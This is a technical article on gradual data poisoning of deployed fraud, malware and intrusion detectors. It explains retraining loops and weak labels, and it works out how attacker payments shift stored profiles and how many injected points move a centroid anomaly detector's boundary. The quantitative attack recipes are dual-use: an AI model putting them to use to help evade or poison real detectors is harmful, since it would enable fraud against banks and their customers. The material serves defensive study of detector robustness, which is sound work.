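# Gradual data poisoning of deployed fraud and security detectors

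## How a deployed detector keeps learning from its inputs

Gradual data poisoning slowly corrupts a machine-learning model through the data it learns from. An attacker supplies many inputs over days or months. Each looks ordinary enough to enter the training data, and together they change what the model later flags or lets through. Fraud and security detectors are vulnerable because banks, network operators and antivirus firms keep updating them after deployment, and much of the new training data comes from traffic that criminals can send. Understanding the attack requires knowing how these updates normally work, and that a fair amount of the data is wrong even without an attack.

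### From event to alert

A detector is a model that scores events, such as card payments, website requests or email attachments, and raises an alert when a score passes a threshold. The score is often an estimated probability of fraud. Software turns each event into features, the numbers and categories that the model takes as input. For a card payment, these may include the amount, the shop, the hour and how the payment compares with the customer's average, which comes from a stored profile, a running summary of past behaviour.

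A false positive is a harmless event that the detector flags; a false negative is a harmful event that it passes. Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces false negatives but adds many false positives, because fraud is rare. The European Banking Authority, or EBA (2025), put payment fraud at about 0.002% of the value of transactions in the European Economic Area in 2024, or €4.2 billion. The share can be higher by number of payments. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, analysed European online card data in which about 0.2% of payments were fraudulent. Suppose a bank handles a million payments at that rate, 2,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of the frauds while flagging only 1% of the genuine payments. The bank gets 1,800 true alerts and 9,980 false ones.

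The same calculation applies to malware detection. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro judge files from reports of their behaviour. The model caught 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the harmless files. The researchers considered this too many for practical use, since harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones in real traffic.

Many fraud departments use two thresholds instead of one. As Deng (2026) describes in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, the system approves transactions with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to analysts. The errors to watch for are fraudulent transactions that were approved and legitimate ones that were blocked.

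Detectors also differ in what they learn from. A classifier learns from past cases labeled "fraud" or "genuine" and looks for whatever separates the two groups. An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. One common design, the one-class support vector machine, fits a boundary around known normal points and treats everything outside it as an outlier, as Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) explain in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*. Classifiers dominate card fraud detection, according to Dal Pozzolo's team, although anomaly detectors need no labels. Bad data can mislead a classifier through a wrong label or through odd features under a correct one, but it can mislead an anomaly detector only by getting into the pool of events that stands for "normal".

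### Concept drift, the reason for retraining

Concept drift is change over time in the data, or in what counts as fraud or attack. It can come from ordinary behavior, such as cardholders spending more, and differently, during holidays, or from criminals changing their methods. Drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring, and abrupt drift is the easiest to spot.

A detector that isn't updated becomes less accurate over time. Saul and colleagues trained a conventional malware classifier on one period's files and tracked its performance for a year. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alerts that are correct, fell from 0.975 to 0.91. Updating the same type of model monthly raised the average share of malware caught from 93.6% to 95.8%. In payments, *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) compared a static classifier with a periodically retrained one on nine weeks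 of data from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. When each blocked 5% of transactions, the retrained version caught about four percentage points more of the fraud.

Operators can retrain a detector on a calendar or wait for a statistical test to signal drift. In 400 experiments on malware families, *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared both schedules with no retraining. Waiting for the signal gave accuracy close to that of calendar retraining, with far fewer retrainings. Both schedules train the model on new data, which is the route an attacker would use.

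### The update loop, step by step

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give the fullest account of how a deployed card-fraud detector keeps learning from its inputs, a process that forms a loop. They modelled it on a payment company's working system and tested it on more than 75 million transactions.

1. Event. A payment request arrives. The terminal checks the PIN, the balance and the card's status, and hand-written rules refuse requests that are plainly fraudulent. Software then attaches summaries of the card's recent use to each authorised payment. Anyone who can make a payment can put a record into the system here. So can a faulty terminal or a merchant's broken data feed.
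2. Score. The current model estimates the probability of fraud. If a summary is missing or out of date, the score is wrong even though the payment record and the model are both sound.
3. Decision. The operator ranks the payments by score and raises alerts for the riskiest; the study assumes that investigators can check up to 100 cards a day. No new data comes in at this step, but the ranking settles which payments a person will ever examine, so an error in today's model skews tomorrow's evidence.
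4. Investigation. Investigators call the cardholder and look through other recent payments on the card. A cardholder who misremembers a purchase supplies a wrong answer.
5. Label. The investigator records "genuine" or "fraudulent". Payments that nobody checked get their labels later: fraudulent if the cardholder disputes them, genuine if enough days go by without a dispute. That default lets in wrong labels without anyone making a visible mistake.
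6. Storage. The labelled payments join the training data. Rows can go missing, appear twice or pick up another payment's label, and an intruder with access to the database could edit them directly.
7. Retraining. Usually once, at the end of the day, software fits a new model to a recent span of stored data, the retraining window. The fitting procedure takes every stored label as true unless an engineer has built in a check.
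8. Release. The new model replaces the old one and scores the next day's payments. A test before release helps less than one might hope if the test cases come from the same store. A model that has learned a wrong label then gets credit for reproducing it.

In the main experiments, default labels arrived after seven days, and the model trained on eight days of payments with such labels. A payment with a default label would therefore start to affect the model after a week and continue to do so for eight nightly updates. An investigator's verdict entered the training data the same night and stayed for fifteen nights. Indirect effects can last longer, because each model selects the alerts that lead to later verdicts.

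Some records also influence the detector more than others. The researchers got more precise alerts by training one classifier on the verdicts alone and another on the delayed labels, then averaging the two scores, than by training a single classifier on all the records. Verdicts are current but scarce, and averaging gives them half the total weight, so one wrong verdict can do far more harm than one wrong default label.

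Adding records to the training loop is much easier than controlling what the detector learns from them. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) judge that the daily volume of transactions would make it extremely hard for even many fraudsters working in parallel to inject enough to affect training, but they report no measurement. Their judgement is more persuasive for the huge pool of default labels than for the few hundred or few thousand verdicts.

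### Why the labels are weak

The labels for a detector's inputs arrive late. A cardholder may not read a statement for weeks, and processing the dispute takes more time, so a month's delay is ordinary. Malware labels are also delayed. The survey *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) reports that antivirus products took about 19 days to detect the majority of threats in two collections of samples. Hand-labelling is too slow to remove the delay. *TESSERACT* (2018), a study of bias in malware experiments, cites an estimate that an average company could label 80 files a day, while Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malicious files daily in 2025. Some researchers avoid the wait by using the classifier's own predictions as labels, but the survey warns that this opens the model to poisoning. A malicious file that the model misses would enter the training data labelled as harmless.

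The default label for unchecked events has a respectable statistical argument behind it. Carcillo and colleagues, working with the payment processor Worldline, describe a method that deliberately adds unchecked payments to the training data as genuine. With fraud at 0.2%, a payment picked at random is almost certainly honest. That is true of the pool as a whole and much less comforting for the fraud class. Take the million payments again and let 200 of the 2,000 frauds escape both the investigators and the cardholders. Only about one in 5,000 of the records marked "genuine" is wrong, yet a tenth of all the frauds now count as examples of honest spending. (How much damage a given rate of wrong labels does varies widely between detectors.)

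Estimates of how many frauds are missing from the official list are rare, but *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) offers one. On a single day, its method flagged 466 accounts, of which only 81 were on the platform's list of known fraudsters, an apparent precision of 17%. Of the remaining accounts, 20 were checked, and the platform had since deactivated all of them, with case notes consistent with payment fraud. The study concludes that the true precision was at least 87%. Twenty accounts is a small sample, and deactivation does not prove guilt. Still, a model trained that day with unlisted accounts labeled as honest would have received hundreds of probable fraudsters with the wrong label.

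The true outcome of a blocked payment never appears. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an eBay training set with 2.06 million labeled approved payments and 3.91 million unlabeled blocked ones, though these counts need not match the share of payments that eBay refuses. Tan and colleagues point out that a missed fraud tends to surface later as a chargeback (the reversal of a payment after a dispute), whereas a wrongly blocked payment leaves no trace of the mistake. A detector can therefore keep blocking legitimate payments indefinitely. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) describes the extreme case in consumer lending, where a model keeps refusing a whole group of applicants, so the group never enters the training data and nothing corrects the model.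 One of the paper's remedies is to approve some cases at random and observe the outcomes. Fraud departments can do very little of this, because each randomly chosen case takes an investigator away from a suspicious one.

Investigators' verdicts are the best labels, but they come from a biased sample because the model selects the cases investigators review. Importance weighting, a standard statistical correction, gives a record less weight the more likely it was to enter the sample. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried it, the alerts became less precise. Records that looked more like fraud were more likely to be selected, so the correction reduced the weight of the records most likely to be fraudulent. The same correction worked when the researchers instead sampled at random from payments above €500, a rule that doesn't depend on whether a payment is fraudulent.

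### Corruption with no attacker

A detector can go wrong through this loop even without an adversary. A fraud that nobody reports is recorded as "genuine", so the next model scores similar payments a little lower. A few more of them then escape the alert list and, if their victims do not notice either, enter the training data as genuine too. Disputes slow the process but cannot catch what cardholders overlook. The same can happen in industrial monitoring. If a pressure sensor reads slightly higher each week as it ages, an anomaly detector that retrains on recent readings learns to treat each small increase as normal, and after a year it accepts a value that would have set off an alarm in the first month.

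Data feeds also break suddenly. Cloudflare (2025), which carries traffic for many websites, described a failure in its bot detector, a model that scores each request for signs of automation. The model reads a file of features that the company refreshes every few minutes. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions made the query behind that file return duplicate rows. Cloudflare's newer software failed on the oversized file. The older software kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many legitimate visitors. Staff at first suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page happened to go down at the same time. They recovered by restoring an earlier version of the file.

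The model's learned parameters never changed in that incident, so the model was not corrupted. It would have been if a system had stored those zero scores as labels for the next round of training. An automated test caught the errors within minutes, but errors that go unnoticed are more worrying for a system that learns. Google's paper *Data Validation for Machine Learning* identifies the tendency of machine-learning pipelines to keep running on faulty data as a main difficulty, and it describes a checking system that hundreds of the company's product teams use for this reason.

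An engineer cannot tell from the stored records alone whether a fault or an attacker produced them. If an ageing sensor and a patient intruder leave identical readings, retraining on those readings produces the same model, and any statistic computed from them is also the same. To tell the two cases apart, the engineer needs information from another source, such as a second sensor, a maintenance log or evidence of who sent the data.

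Deng proves a related limit. No number of old labels can establish the error rate of today's automatic decisions without an assumption about how fast things change. The proof constructs two worlds in which everything observed so far is identical, including every label that has arrived, but today's automatic decisions are all right in one and all wrong in the other.

Drift detectors, which signal when new data no longer resembles old data, are also vulnerable to adversaries. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) observes that most of them treat drift as independent of the deployed model, whereas an adversary changes behaviour in response to that model. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) adds that injected data can trigger a false alarm in a stable period and slow adaptation during a real change. The usual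 response to an alarm is to retrain on the newest data, which is a poor response if that data is poisoned.

All of this requires the system to retain something from one event to the next. Inputs cannot gradually poison a model that never updates and stores nothing. Attackers can still disguise an event so that the model misjudges it, which is evasion, and concept drift will still reduce the model's accuracy. But a system that contains a frozen model may still update or store data elsewhere. The language model that Tan and colleagues use to score payments is frozen and has no memory of its own, but earlier payments can still affect later decisions. The model reads a window of the customer's recent transactions, and a weekly process adds and retires rules that can overturn its borderline decisions.

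## Changing the model, the input or the stored profile

A payment that a bank would have blocked in January may go through in June because the bank's model has changed, the fraudster has disguised the payment, or the customer's stored profile has changed. An investigator can tell these cases apart by checking what is different afterwards.

A detector's score is a function f(θ, x, p), where θ is the model's learned parameters, x is the submitted event, and p is the stored profile that the software looks up to interpret the event. Data poisoning changes θ, so the new model can misjudge payments from any customer, including customers the attacker never touched. Evasion changes only x, so the detector stays the same and the attacker has to disguise each fraudulent payment separately. An attacker can also change p without changing θ, by making payments that the software adds to its running summary.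 The model then applies the same rule to a customer who seems to spend more. Like poisoning, this has a lasting effect, but normally only on the account whose profile changed.

### Older and current names

Older research calls poisoning "causative" and evasion "exploratory". *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) defines the terms by what the attacker can manipulate. An exploratory attacker can manipulate only the data that the finished model scores, while a causative attacker can also manipulate the training data.

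The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead sorts attacks by stage. Its current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage. Under this taxonomy, a poisoning attacker must control some training data but not later inputs. The exception is a backdoor, a learned flaw that appears only when an input contains the attacker's chosen pattern.

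These definitions work best for a model that is trained once and then deployed. A detector that retrains every night scores a payment today and trains on it next week, so the attacker needs no separate access to the training data. In their 2023 paper on fraud detection, Lunghi and colleagues describe evasion as the work of attackers who cannot access the training set. But a fraudster whose payment goes through has usually added a row to that set, even if one row makes no measurable difference.

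Attacks on stored profiles fit the classification schemes even less well. NIST's index of attacks on predictive systems lists six kinds of poisoning but has no entry for shifting a stored profile. If attacks are sorted by stage, this one would count as evasion because it happens after deployment, even though it leaves the profile changed.

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), a paper on a general-purpose payment model, distinguishes evasion from "account nurturing", which builds up routine-looking activity before later misuse. Across 2,880 annotated account histories, the model's internal representations of the two groups fell into largely separate regions. One region, dominated by evasion, contained many rapid retries: after a response from the payment system, 95.6% of the adjusted attempts went to the same merchant, with a median gap of 4.8 minutes. Outside that region and its surroundings,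 the figures were 70.7% and 22.8 hours. The two kinds of fraud therefore look different in practice, but this doesn't show that the model can distinguish a nurtured account from an honest one with the same routine, which is the harder problem.

### Hiding inside a fixed profile

A group at the Politecnico di Milano carried out the early studies of evasion in online banking. In *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (2018), Carminati, Polino and colleagues tested Banksealer, which ranks payments by risk for a bank's analysts. Banksealer stores how often each value, such as a recipient, a time of day or a range of amounts, has occurred in a customer's past payments. A new payment's anomaly score is a weighted sum of log(1/f) over its features, where f is the normalized frequency of the feature's value for that customer, so rare values add the most. The system multiplies this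 score by the amount to get the payment's risk. It also keeps a separate profile of totals and daily and monthly counts, and raises an alarm when one exceeds the customer's mean plus one standard deviation.

The researchers had 718,927 transfers by 92,653 customers of a large Italian bank, from December 2012 to August 2013. The bank knew of no frauds among them, so the researchers generated some with the help of its staff. They built the profiles from seven months of data and tested on the last month. When malware diverted a customer's own transfer to another domestic account, the 1% of payments ranked riskiest included 45% of the frauds with personal profiles, compared with 18% with a single profile for the whole bank.

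The team then simulated an attacker who knew the algorithm and most of the customer's past behavior. This attacker could choose only the amount and time of each payment, since the recipient had to be an accomplice's account. An optimization program looked for the largest total theft that kept each payment in the lower half of the risk ranking and the totals below the alarm thresholds.

The disguise only partly worked. In the version with about a hundred frauds, the top 1% of the ranking contained 19% of the frauds against customers with ample history, and the top 5% contained all of them. With customers who had little history included, analysts would have had to review the top 11%, or about 8,000 payments, to find every fraud, but the bank's staff could review only between 1% and 5%. The unfamiliar recipient may explain why payments meant for the lower half of the ranking ended up so near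 the top. This was evasion, because the attacker imitated the customer's normal behavior while the stored profiles stayed fixed throughout the test month.

### Practising on a surrogate

In the 2020 study, Carminati and colleagues tested six detectors against an attacker who had built a surrogate model, an imitation of the bank's detector. The attacker trained the surrogate on old bank data and used a month of the victim's payments to work out the averages and counts that the bank would compute. The attacker then ran each planned fraud through the surrogate and submitted only those it classified as legitimate.

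The researchers trained the bank's detectors on payments from October 2014 to January 2015 and attacked them in February. Their three attack plans ranged from 20 payments of €2,500 per victim to five payments of €15,000, and they assumed that the bank would investigate the riskiest 1% of payments. The table gives the range of results across the three plans for an attacker with no knowledge of the bank's detector. An "attack" is the whole series of frauds against one victim.

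| Detector | Ordinary test frauds caught | Submitted disguised frauds that passed | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees voting) | 96% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 94% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Anomaly detector plus analyst feedback | 90% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 87% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of features) | 46% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
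| Banksealer | 12% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

The random forest result is the most informative, because that detector missed only 4% of ordinary frauds but at least 60% of the disguised ones. The high evasion rates for logistic regression and Banksealer are less informative, because those detectors missed most ordinary frauds too. Most individual disguised frauds got past the random forest, but repeating them raised the risk of detection, and an attacker had at best a 32% chance of completing a whole series undetected.

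Partial knowledge of the bank's system helped little. Against the neural network, an attacker who also knew how the bank computed its features got 85–93% of frauds through, hardly more than without that knowledge. An attacker with a complete copy of the detector was never caught, but had to submit far fewer frauds to achieve this. Under the plan with five payments per victim, this attacker therefore stole €7.7 million from the bank with the random forest, slightly less than the €8.1 million stolen without inside knowledge.

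All these frauds were synthetic and both datasets came from one bank, so the exact rates may not hold at other banks. But the design was realistic in that the attacker could submit only raw payments. Many methods from image recognition adjust a model's input features directly. In banking, those features include averages and counts, and there may be no real payment that produces the desired combination. In *Foe for Fraud* (2025), for example, the attack got a fraudulent payment past a logistic regression by shifting abstract features by about 2.2 while leaving the amount and time almost unchanged. Each abstract feature was a statistical mixture of the original data, so a cardholder could not enter it at a checkout.

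### Evasion by trial and error

Both Milan studies assume that the attacker has seen the victim's past payments, perhaps through malware on the victim's device. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) argue that this requirement limits the scale of such attacks, because stealing a card is much easier than infecting its owner's device. Their attacker has no payment history and no training data. The attacker controls some features of a payment, such as the amount, knows but cannot change others, such as the card's details, and does not know the rest, such as the summaries of past use. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the controllable values, submits the payment and adjusts its strategy according to whether the payment passes. It cannot practise without risk, because every query is an attempted fraud and the fraudster may lose a card if the payment is refused.

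On simulated payments with all the summaries hidden, 80% of the first 300 frauds and 97% of the first 4,000 got past a neural network, but only 28% of the 4,000 got past a random forest. The two detectors had caught almost the same share of ordinary frauds, 81% and 82%, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. The random forest did worse on real European card data from 2013, where 64% of the 4,000 frauds got past it with a quarter of the features fixed and half unknown.

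These rates are hard to apply to a working bank. The detectors did not retrain during the attack, which made the attacker's task easier. But the researchers also used equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments, which made it harder, because a detector can reasonably flag far more payments in that mix than when fraud is rare. The attack is evasion because only the attacker's program learned during it, while the bank's model and the victims' profiles did not change.

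Real evasion often looks cruder. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that identified 100 deliberate attempts to fool the detector among 4,600 samples it had marked as uncertain. The attackers used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images. Lunghi and colleagues point to earlier evidence that most card fraudsters pay little attention to the cardholder's previous spending.

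### How small payments move a profile

Suppose that a bank keeps a running average, a, of a customer's payments and flags any payment above 1.5 times that average. Each accepted payment x moves the average by 10% of the difference:

new average = a + 0.1 × (x − a)

The average starts at €100, which puts the limit at €150. An attacker who always pays the maximum, 1.5a, raises the average by 0.1 × 0.5a, or 5%, each time. The limit rises at the same rate, so after n payments it is €150 × 1.05ⁿ. After 39 payments the average is about €670 and the limit about €1,006, so a €1,000 payment passes. The bank has not retrained its model and has applied its rule correctly at every step.

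The process is slow and conspicuous. The 39 payments total about €17,100, and the last one is already €958. If the account belongs to a victim, the thief has taken that money, and the victim could have noticed any of the payments. Nurturing makes more sense for a fraudster who controls the account and pays accomplices, since there is no victim to complain.

Honest payments limit how far the attacker can raise the average. Suppose each payment is equally likely to be the attacker's maximum or an honest €100. If the current average is a, the expected payment is 0.5 × 1.5a + 0.5 × €100, or 0.75a + €50. This equals a when a is €200, so the expected average settles there, and the detector then accepts payments up to €300. Chance runs of one kind of payment would typically move the average about €50 either way. Updating by 5% instead of 10% would slow the rise, but the expected average would still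 settle at €200 because the update rate cancels out of the calculation.

The ceiling depends on the attacker's share of the payments, s. The expected average settles at €100 × (1 − s)/(1 − 1.5s), which is €200 when s is one half and €400 when s is three fifths. If s is two thirds or more, there is no ceiling.

Two thirds of one customer's payments is a modest number, although no fraudster could supply two thirds of a whole bank's. Among customers in the 2020 Milan study who made more than five payments a month, the median was 11, so 22 extra payments in a month would be enough to make up two thirds of the total. A bank's large transaction volume, which Lunghi and colleagues saw as an obstacle to poisoning, therefore does not protect individual profiles. Because a personal profile is based on one person's behavior, it can detect subtle frauds but is also easy to shift.

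Real profiles often contain more than an average. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the payment company Ant International uses to score each payment from the user's earlier transactions. The model was trained on summaries of several later events instead of just the next one, partly because a slow build-up of routine activity only becomes visible over many events. In the company's evaluation, chargeback losses were 37.7% lower than with the previous system, but that figure covers all kinds of fraud, and there is no separate result for nurtured accounts.

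Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, found similar trade-offs in a benchmark for AI agents that spend money. Some checks need only the current request, such as whether the payee is the expected one. If the necessary information is missing, the system can safely refuse. A check based on history cannot do that, because every new customer lacks a history, and the authors warn that a patient counterparty can shift the baseline. (The memory that some language-model agents keep between tasks has the same weakness.)

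Their benchmark includes "ratchet" attacks, in which each payment complies with policy and only the pattern is suspicious. Detectors flagged 89% of these attacks and 6.5% of clean sessions. With only 26 ratchet attacks in the test, the margin of error was about 19 percentage points. Erasing the history between sessions did not change the detectors' performance, so they were catching patterns within a single session. The benchmark did not test whether they would catch an attacker who spreads the same increases over months.

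### One fraud, several effects

A single payment can evade a detector, shift a stored profile and poison the next model. Suppose a thief evades the detector by keeping a purchase on a stolen card small enough to pass. The software then adds the purchase to the running average in the card's profile. If nobody disputes the payment, it also enters the next model's training data with the default label "genuine".

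A fraud has to evade the detector before it can distort what the next model learns about fraud. If the detector flags the payment, an investigator will probably label it as fraud, and the next model gets better at catching similar ones. A thief who cares only about the immediate purchase can contribute to poisoning by accident. Someone could also deliberately choose frauds that shift the retrained model's decisions, which Carminati and colleagues suggested in 2020 as a topic for future research.

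Once the cardholder reports the fraud, the bank can correct the label and rebuild the model from the corrected records, so that the payment no longer counts as genuine. However, the running average still includes the payment unless the bank also recomputes the profile. Under the 10% rule, a payment's weight in the average shrinks by a tenth with every later payment, so after 22 more payments it has fallen to about a tenth of its original value.

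### Scoring the same event again

An engineer can find out why a detector let an event through by scoring the same input with the old and new models and with the old and new profiles. This requires saved copies of the models and profiles, including the profile from before the suspicious activity began.

Continue the example and suppose that the customer's average has risen from €100 to €200. Meanwhile, retraining has loosened the model, which now flags payments above twice the average instead of 1.5 times. The four combinations have different limits:

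| Payment | Old model, old profile (limit €150) | New model, old profile (€200) | Old model, new profile (€300) | New model, new profile (€400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €140 | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| €180 | flagged | passes | passes | passes |
| €250 | flagged | flagged | passes | passes |
| €350 | flagged | flagged | flagged | passes |

The €140 payment would have passed before either change. If it was a fraud, the fraudster used evasion by choosing an amount the system already accepted. An engineer can confirm this by scoring a larger, undisguised version with the same model and profile. The €250 payment passes because the profile changed. Either the new model or the new profile alone would have let the €180 payment through. The €350 payment passes only with both, so an engineer who tested each one separately in the old system would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

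Customers whose stored profiles have not changed are a useful control. If the old model flags a €180 payment from a customer whose average is still €100, and the new model passes it, the difference must come from the model.

Many banks investigate a fixed share of payments rather than every payment above a fixed score. The Milan researchers assumed the top 1%, and Ant International intervenes in 0.5% of traffic. A payment can then drop off the alert list only because other payments that day looked riskier. The engineer therefore needs to rank the replayed payment within the same batch each time to tell changes in the detector from changes in the traffic.

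A replay also doesn't show whether a change came from an attack or from concept drift, such as a customer starting to pay a higher rent. If the replay points to the profile, the engineer then has to find out who made the payments that changed it. If it points to the model, the engineer has to examine the records that entered the retraining window between the two versions.

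## How small steps move an anomaly detector's idea of normal

Many anomaly detectors keep a running average similar to the one a fraudster can push up with small payments. The detector averages everything it has accepted as normal, rather than one customer's payments, and flags whatever lies too far from that average. Because this average is the model itself, moving it can change the decision on any event the detector scores. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) worked out how far an attacker can move the average and how many inputs that takes.

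### A ball around the average

An event's features, written as a list of numbers, give a point in a space with one dimension per number. The detector averages the n points in its training data to get a centre, c. It accepts a new point x if the distance from x to c is at most a chosen radius, r, and flags it otherwise. The accepted region is therefore a ball around c, or a disc in two dimensions.

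This method is crude but fast, and several intrusion detection systems have used it. It can also draw more complicated boundaries by using a kernel, a function that compares points as if they had first been mapped into another space. The detector fits a ball in that space, and the ball corresponds to an irregular region of the original data. Kloft and Laskov's results also apply to detectors that use a kernel.

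The detector learns only from points it accepts. This seems prudent, since an obvious attack is flagged and cannot influence the model. Each accepted point slightly shifts the centre of the region the detector treats as normal. The radius stays fixed because, in practice, an administrator sets it by hand after looking at false alarms.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious input that lies outside the ball. The attacker can send new data but cannot alter stored data, and knows the algorithm, the centre and the radius. Kloft and Laskov justify assuming this knowledge by arguing that anyone who can observe the same application's traffic can compute nearly the same average.

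### The strongest single step

Suppose that each accepted point moves the centre 1/n of the way towards itself. A point farther from the centre then moves it more, but a point beyond the boundary has no effect. If a point on the boundary, at distance r from the centre, lies at an angle θ to the line from the centre to the target, it moves the centre towards the target by r cos θ/n. The best choice is therefore the boundary point directly between the centre and the target, which moves the centre by r/n. A boundary point at 60 degrees moves it half as far towards the target.

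That step moves the whole ball, so the next boundary point lies slightly farther out than the last one. The attacker then repeats the procedure. The gain from a step doesn't depend on where the centre is, so the attacker loses nothing by taking the largest step every time.

Kloft and Laskov measure progress as D, the distance the centre has moved towards the target, divided by the radius. The attack succeeds when the edge of the ball reaches the target, so the required D is the target's original distance from the edge, measured in radii. For example, a malicious input 1.18 radii from the centre requires a D of 0.18.

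### What forgetting costs

Consider first a detector that never discards anything. It starts with n points, and the attacker supplies every point after that. The k-th injected point is one of n + k, so it moves the centre by 1/(n + k) radii. Adding up i such steps gives

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Turned around, the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, so the cost grows exponentially with distance.

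Now give the detector a fixed memory of n points, so that old data makes way for new. Every step then gains a full 1/n, and D = i/n. The cost grows only in proportion to distance. For a detector with 1,000 starting points, the minimum numbers of injected points are:

| Distance to move the centre | Nothing forgotten | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 198 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,719 | 1,000 |
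| 2 radii | 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |

A detector that keeps all its past data is harder to shift because the legitimate starting data always counts, and so do the attacker's own early points, which lie near the old centre. A fixed window gradually removes both. But removing old data also lets the detector adapt to legitimate changes in behaviour, so an operator cannot stop doing it without losing the benefit of retraining.

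The exponential result came first. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) credit it in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* to a 2005 thesis by Nelson and a 2006 paper by Nelson and Joseph. Nelson (2010) recounts in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* that the question arose from an email virus detector whose designers had never considered that the training data might be malicious.

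Nelson's version covers a detector that retrains in batches. If it retrains T times during the attack, moving the centre by D radii takes at least n[(1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1] points. With n = 1,000 starting points and a single retraining, no number of injected points can move the centre a full radius, because every accepted point lies within one radius of the old centre and the old data still counts. With two retrainings the attacker needs at least 3,000 points, and with ten at least 1,868, which is close to the minimum of 1,719 for continuous updating. Retraining in batches therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can wait for ten retrainings.

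Nelson saw the exponential effort required of an attacker as good news, but conceded that a detector that remembers all its data adapts less and less as data accumulates. Kloft and Laskov say that remembering everything essentially defeats the purpose of online learning.

The speed of the attack also depends on how the detector discards old data. D = i/n is exact for a detector that stores only its centre and moves it by a constant fraction, as the bank's running average does with its 10% updates. Dropping a random stored point gives the same result on average. Many systems instead drop the oldest point, and Kloft and Laskov say only that this can be analyzed in a similar way. Their update formula implies that dropping the oldest point is initially worse for the defender, because the first points dropped are all legitimate while the attacker's points stay. An attacker who supplies all the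 new data would move the centre of a 1,000-point window by one radius after about 694 points instead of 1,000.

A cleverer rule replaces the stored point most similar to the new one, which should keep the training data varied. Kloft and Laskov simulated it with 100 points drawn from a bell-shaped distribution in 2 to 100 dimensions. The centre still moved at a steady rate, which rose with the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the rule did about as well as never discarding points. In high dimensions, it did worse than the simple constant-fraction update because points there are far apart. Even the nearest stored point can be a long way from the new one, so swapping them shifts the average a lot.

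A longer window slows any of these attacks because each point counts for less, but it also slows the detector's response to legitimate change by the same factor.

### Honest data pulls the centre back

An attacker who supplies all the new data is unusual. On a working network most traffic is honest, and it pulls the centre back towards where it started. Let ν be the attacker's share of the incoming training data, and suppose that honest points are centred on the original average. An attacker's point moves the centre forward by 1/n radii. An honest point moves it back by D/n on average, because the centre is now D radii away from typical honest data. The expected change per incoming point is therefore

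[ν − (1 − ν)D]/n

At the start D is zero and the attacker makes steady progress. As D grows, the backward pull gets stronger while the forward push stays the same. They balance when

D = ν/(1 − ν)

and the expected displacement never exceeds this value. The ceiling is simply the number of attacker's points per honest point. To hold the centre 0.18 radii from its original position, the attacker has to send 18 points for every 100 honest ones, for as long as the displacement is needed.

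A 5% share gives a ceiling of about 0.053 radii however long the attack lasts. A 20% share gives a quarter of a radius, and an attacker needs half of all the data to move the centre by one radius, or three quarters to move it by three. Solving for the share gives the smallest one that can reach a given target:

ν = D/(1 + D)

If the required displacement is above the ceiling, the attack fails on average even with unlimited time. (A sentence after this result in the 2012 paper has the inequality the wrong way round.)

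The window length n, like the update rate of the bank's running average, affects only how quickly the centre approaches the ceiling. With a 5% share and a window of 1,000, the centre covers half the possible distance after about 730 incoming points, about 36 of them from the attacker, and 90% after about 2,420. A longer window gives defenders more time to notice the attack but does not reduce the eventual average displacement.

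The ceiling applies to the average outcome, but the centre also varies by chance around that average. Under Kloft and Laskov's bound on this variation, the standard deviation is at most about 0.024 radii for a 5% share and a window of 1,000, which is nearly half the ceiling. For a window of 100,000, it is at most about 0.0024. A longer window therefore permanently lowers a patient attacker's chance of reaching a target just beyond the ceiling through a lucky run. Kloft and Laskov checked the theory by simulating a 5% share with the longer window, using honest points spread evenly over a disc. The average of ten runs closely followed the predicted curve over 500,000 incoming points.

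### Twenty exploits against a web server

Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany to find out how far real attacks lie from normal traffic. They sampled 2,950 of the 145,069 requests as normal data, then generated 69 attacks based on 20 known exploits using Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer defences. They described each request by how often each three-byte sequence occurs in it, scaled so that long and short requests were comparable.

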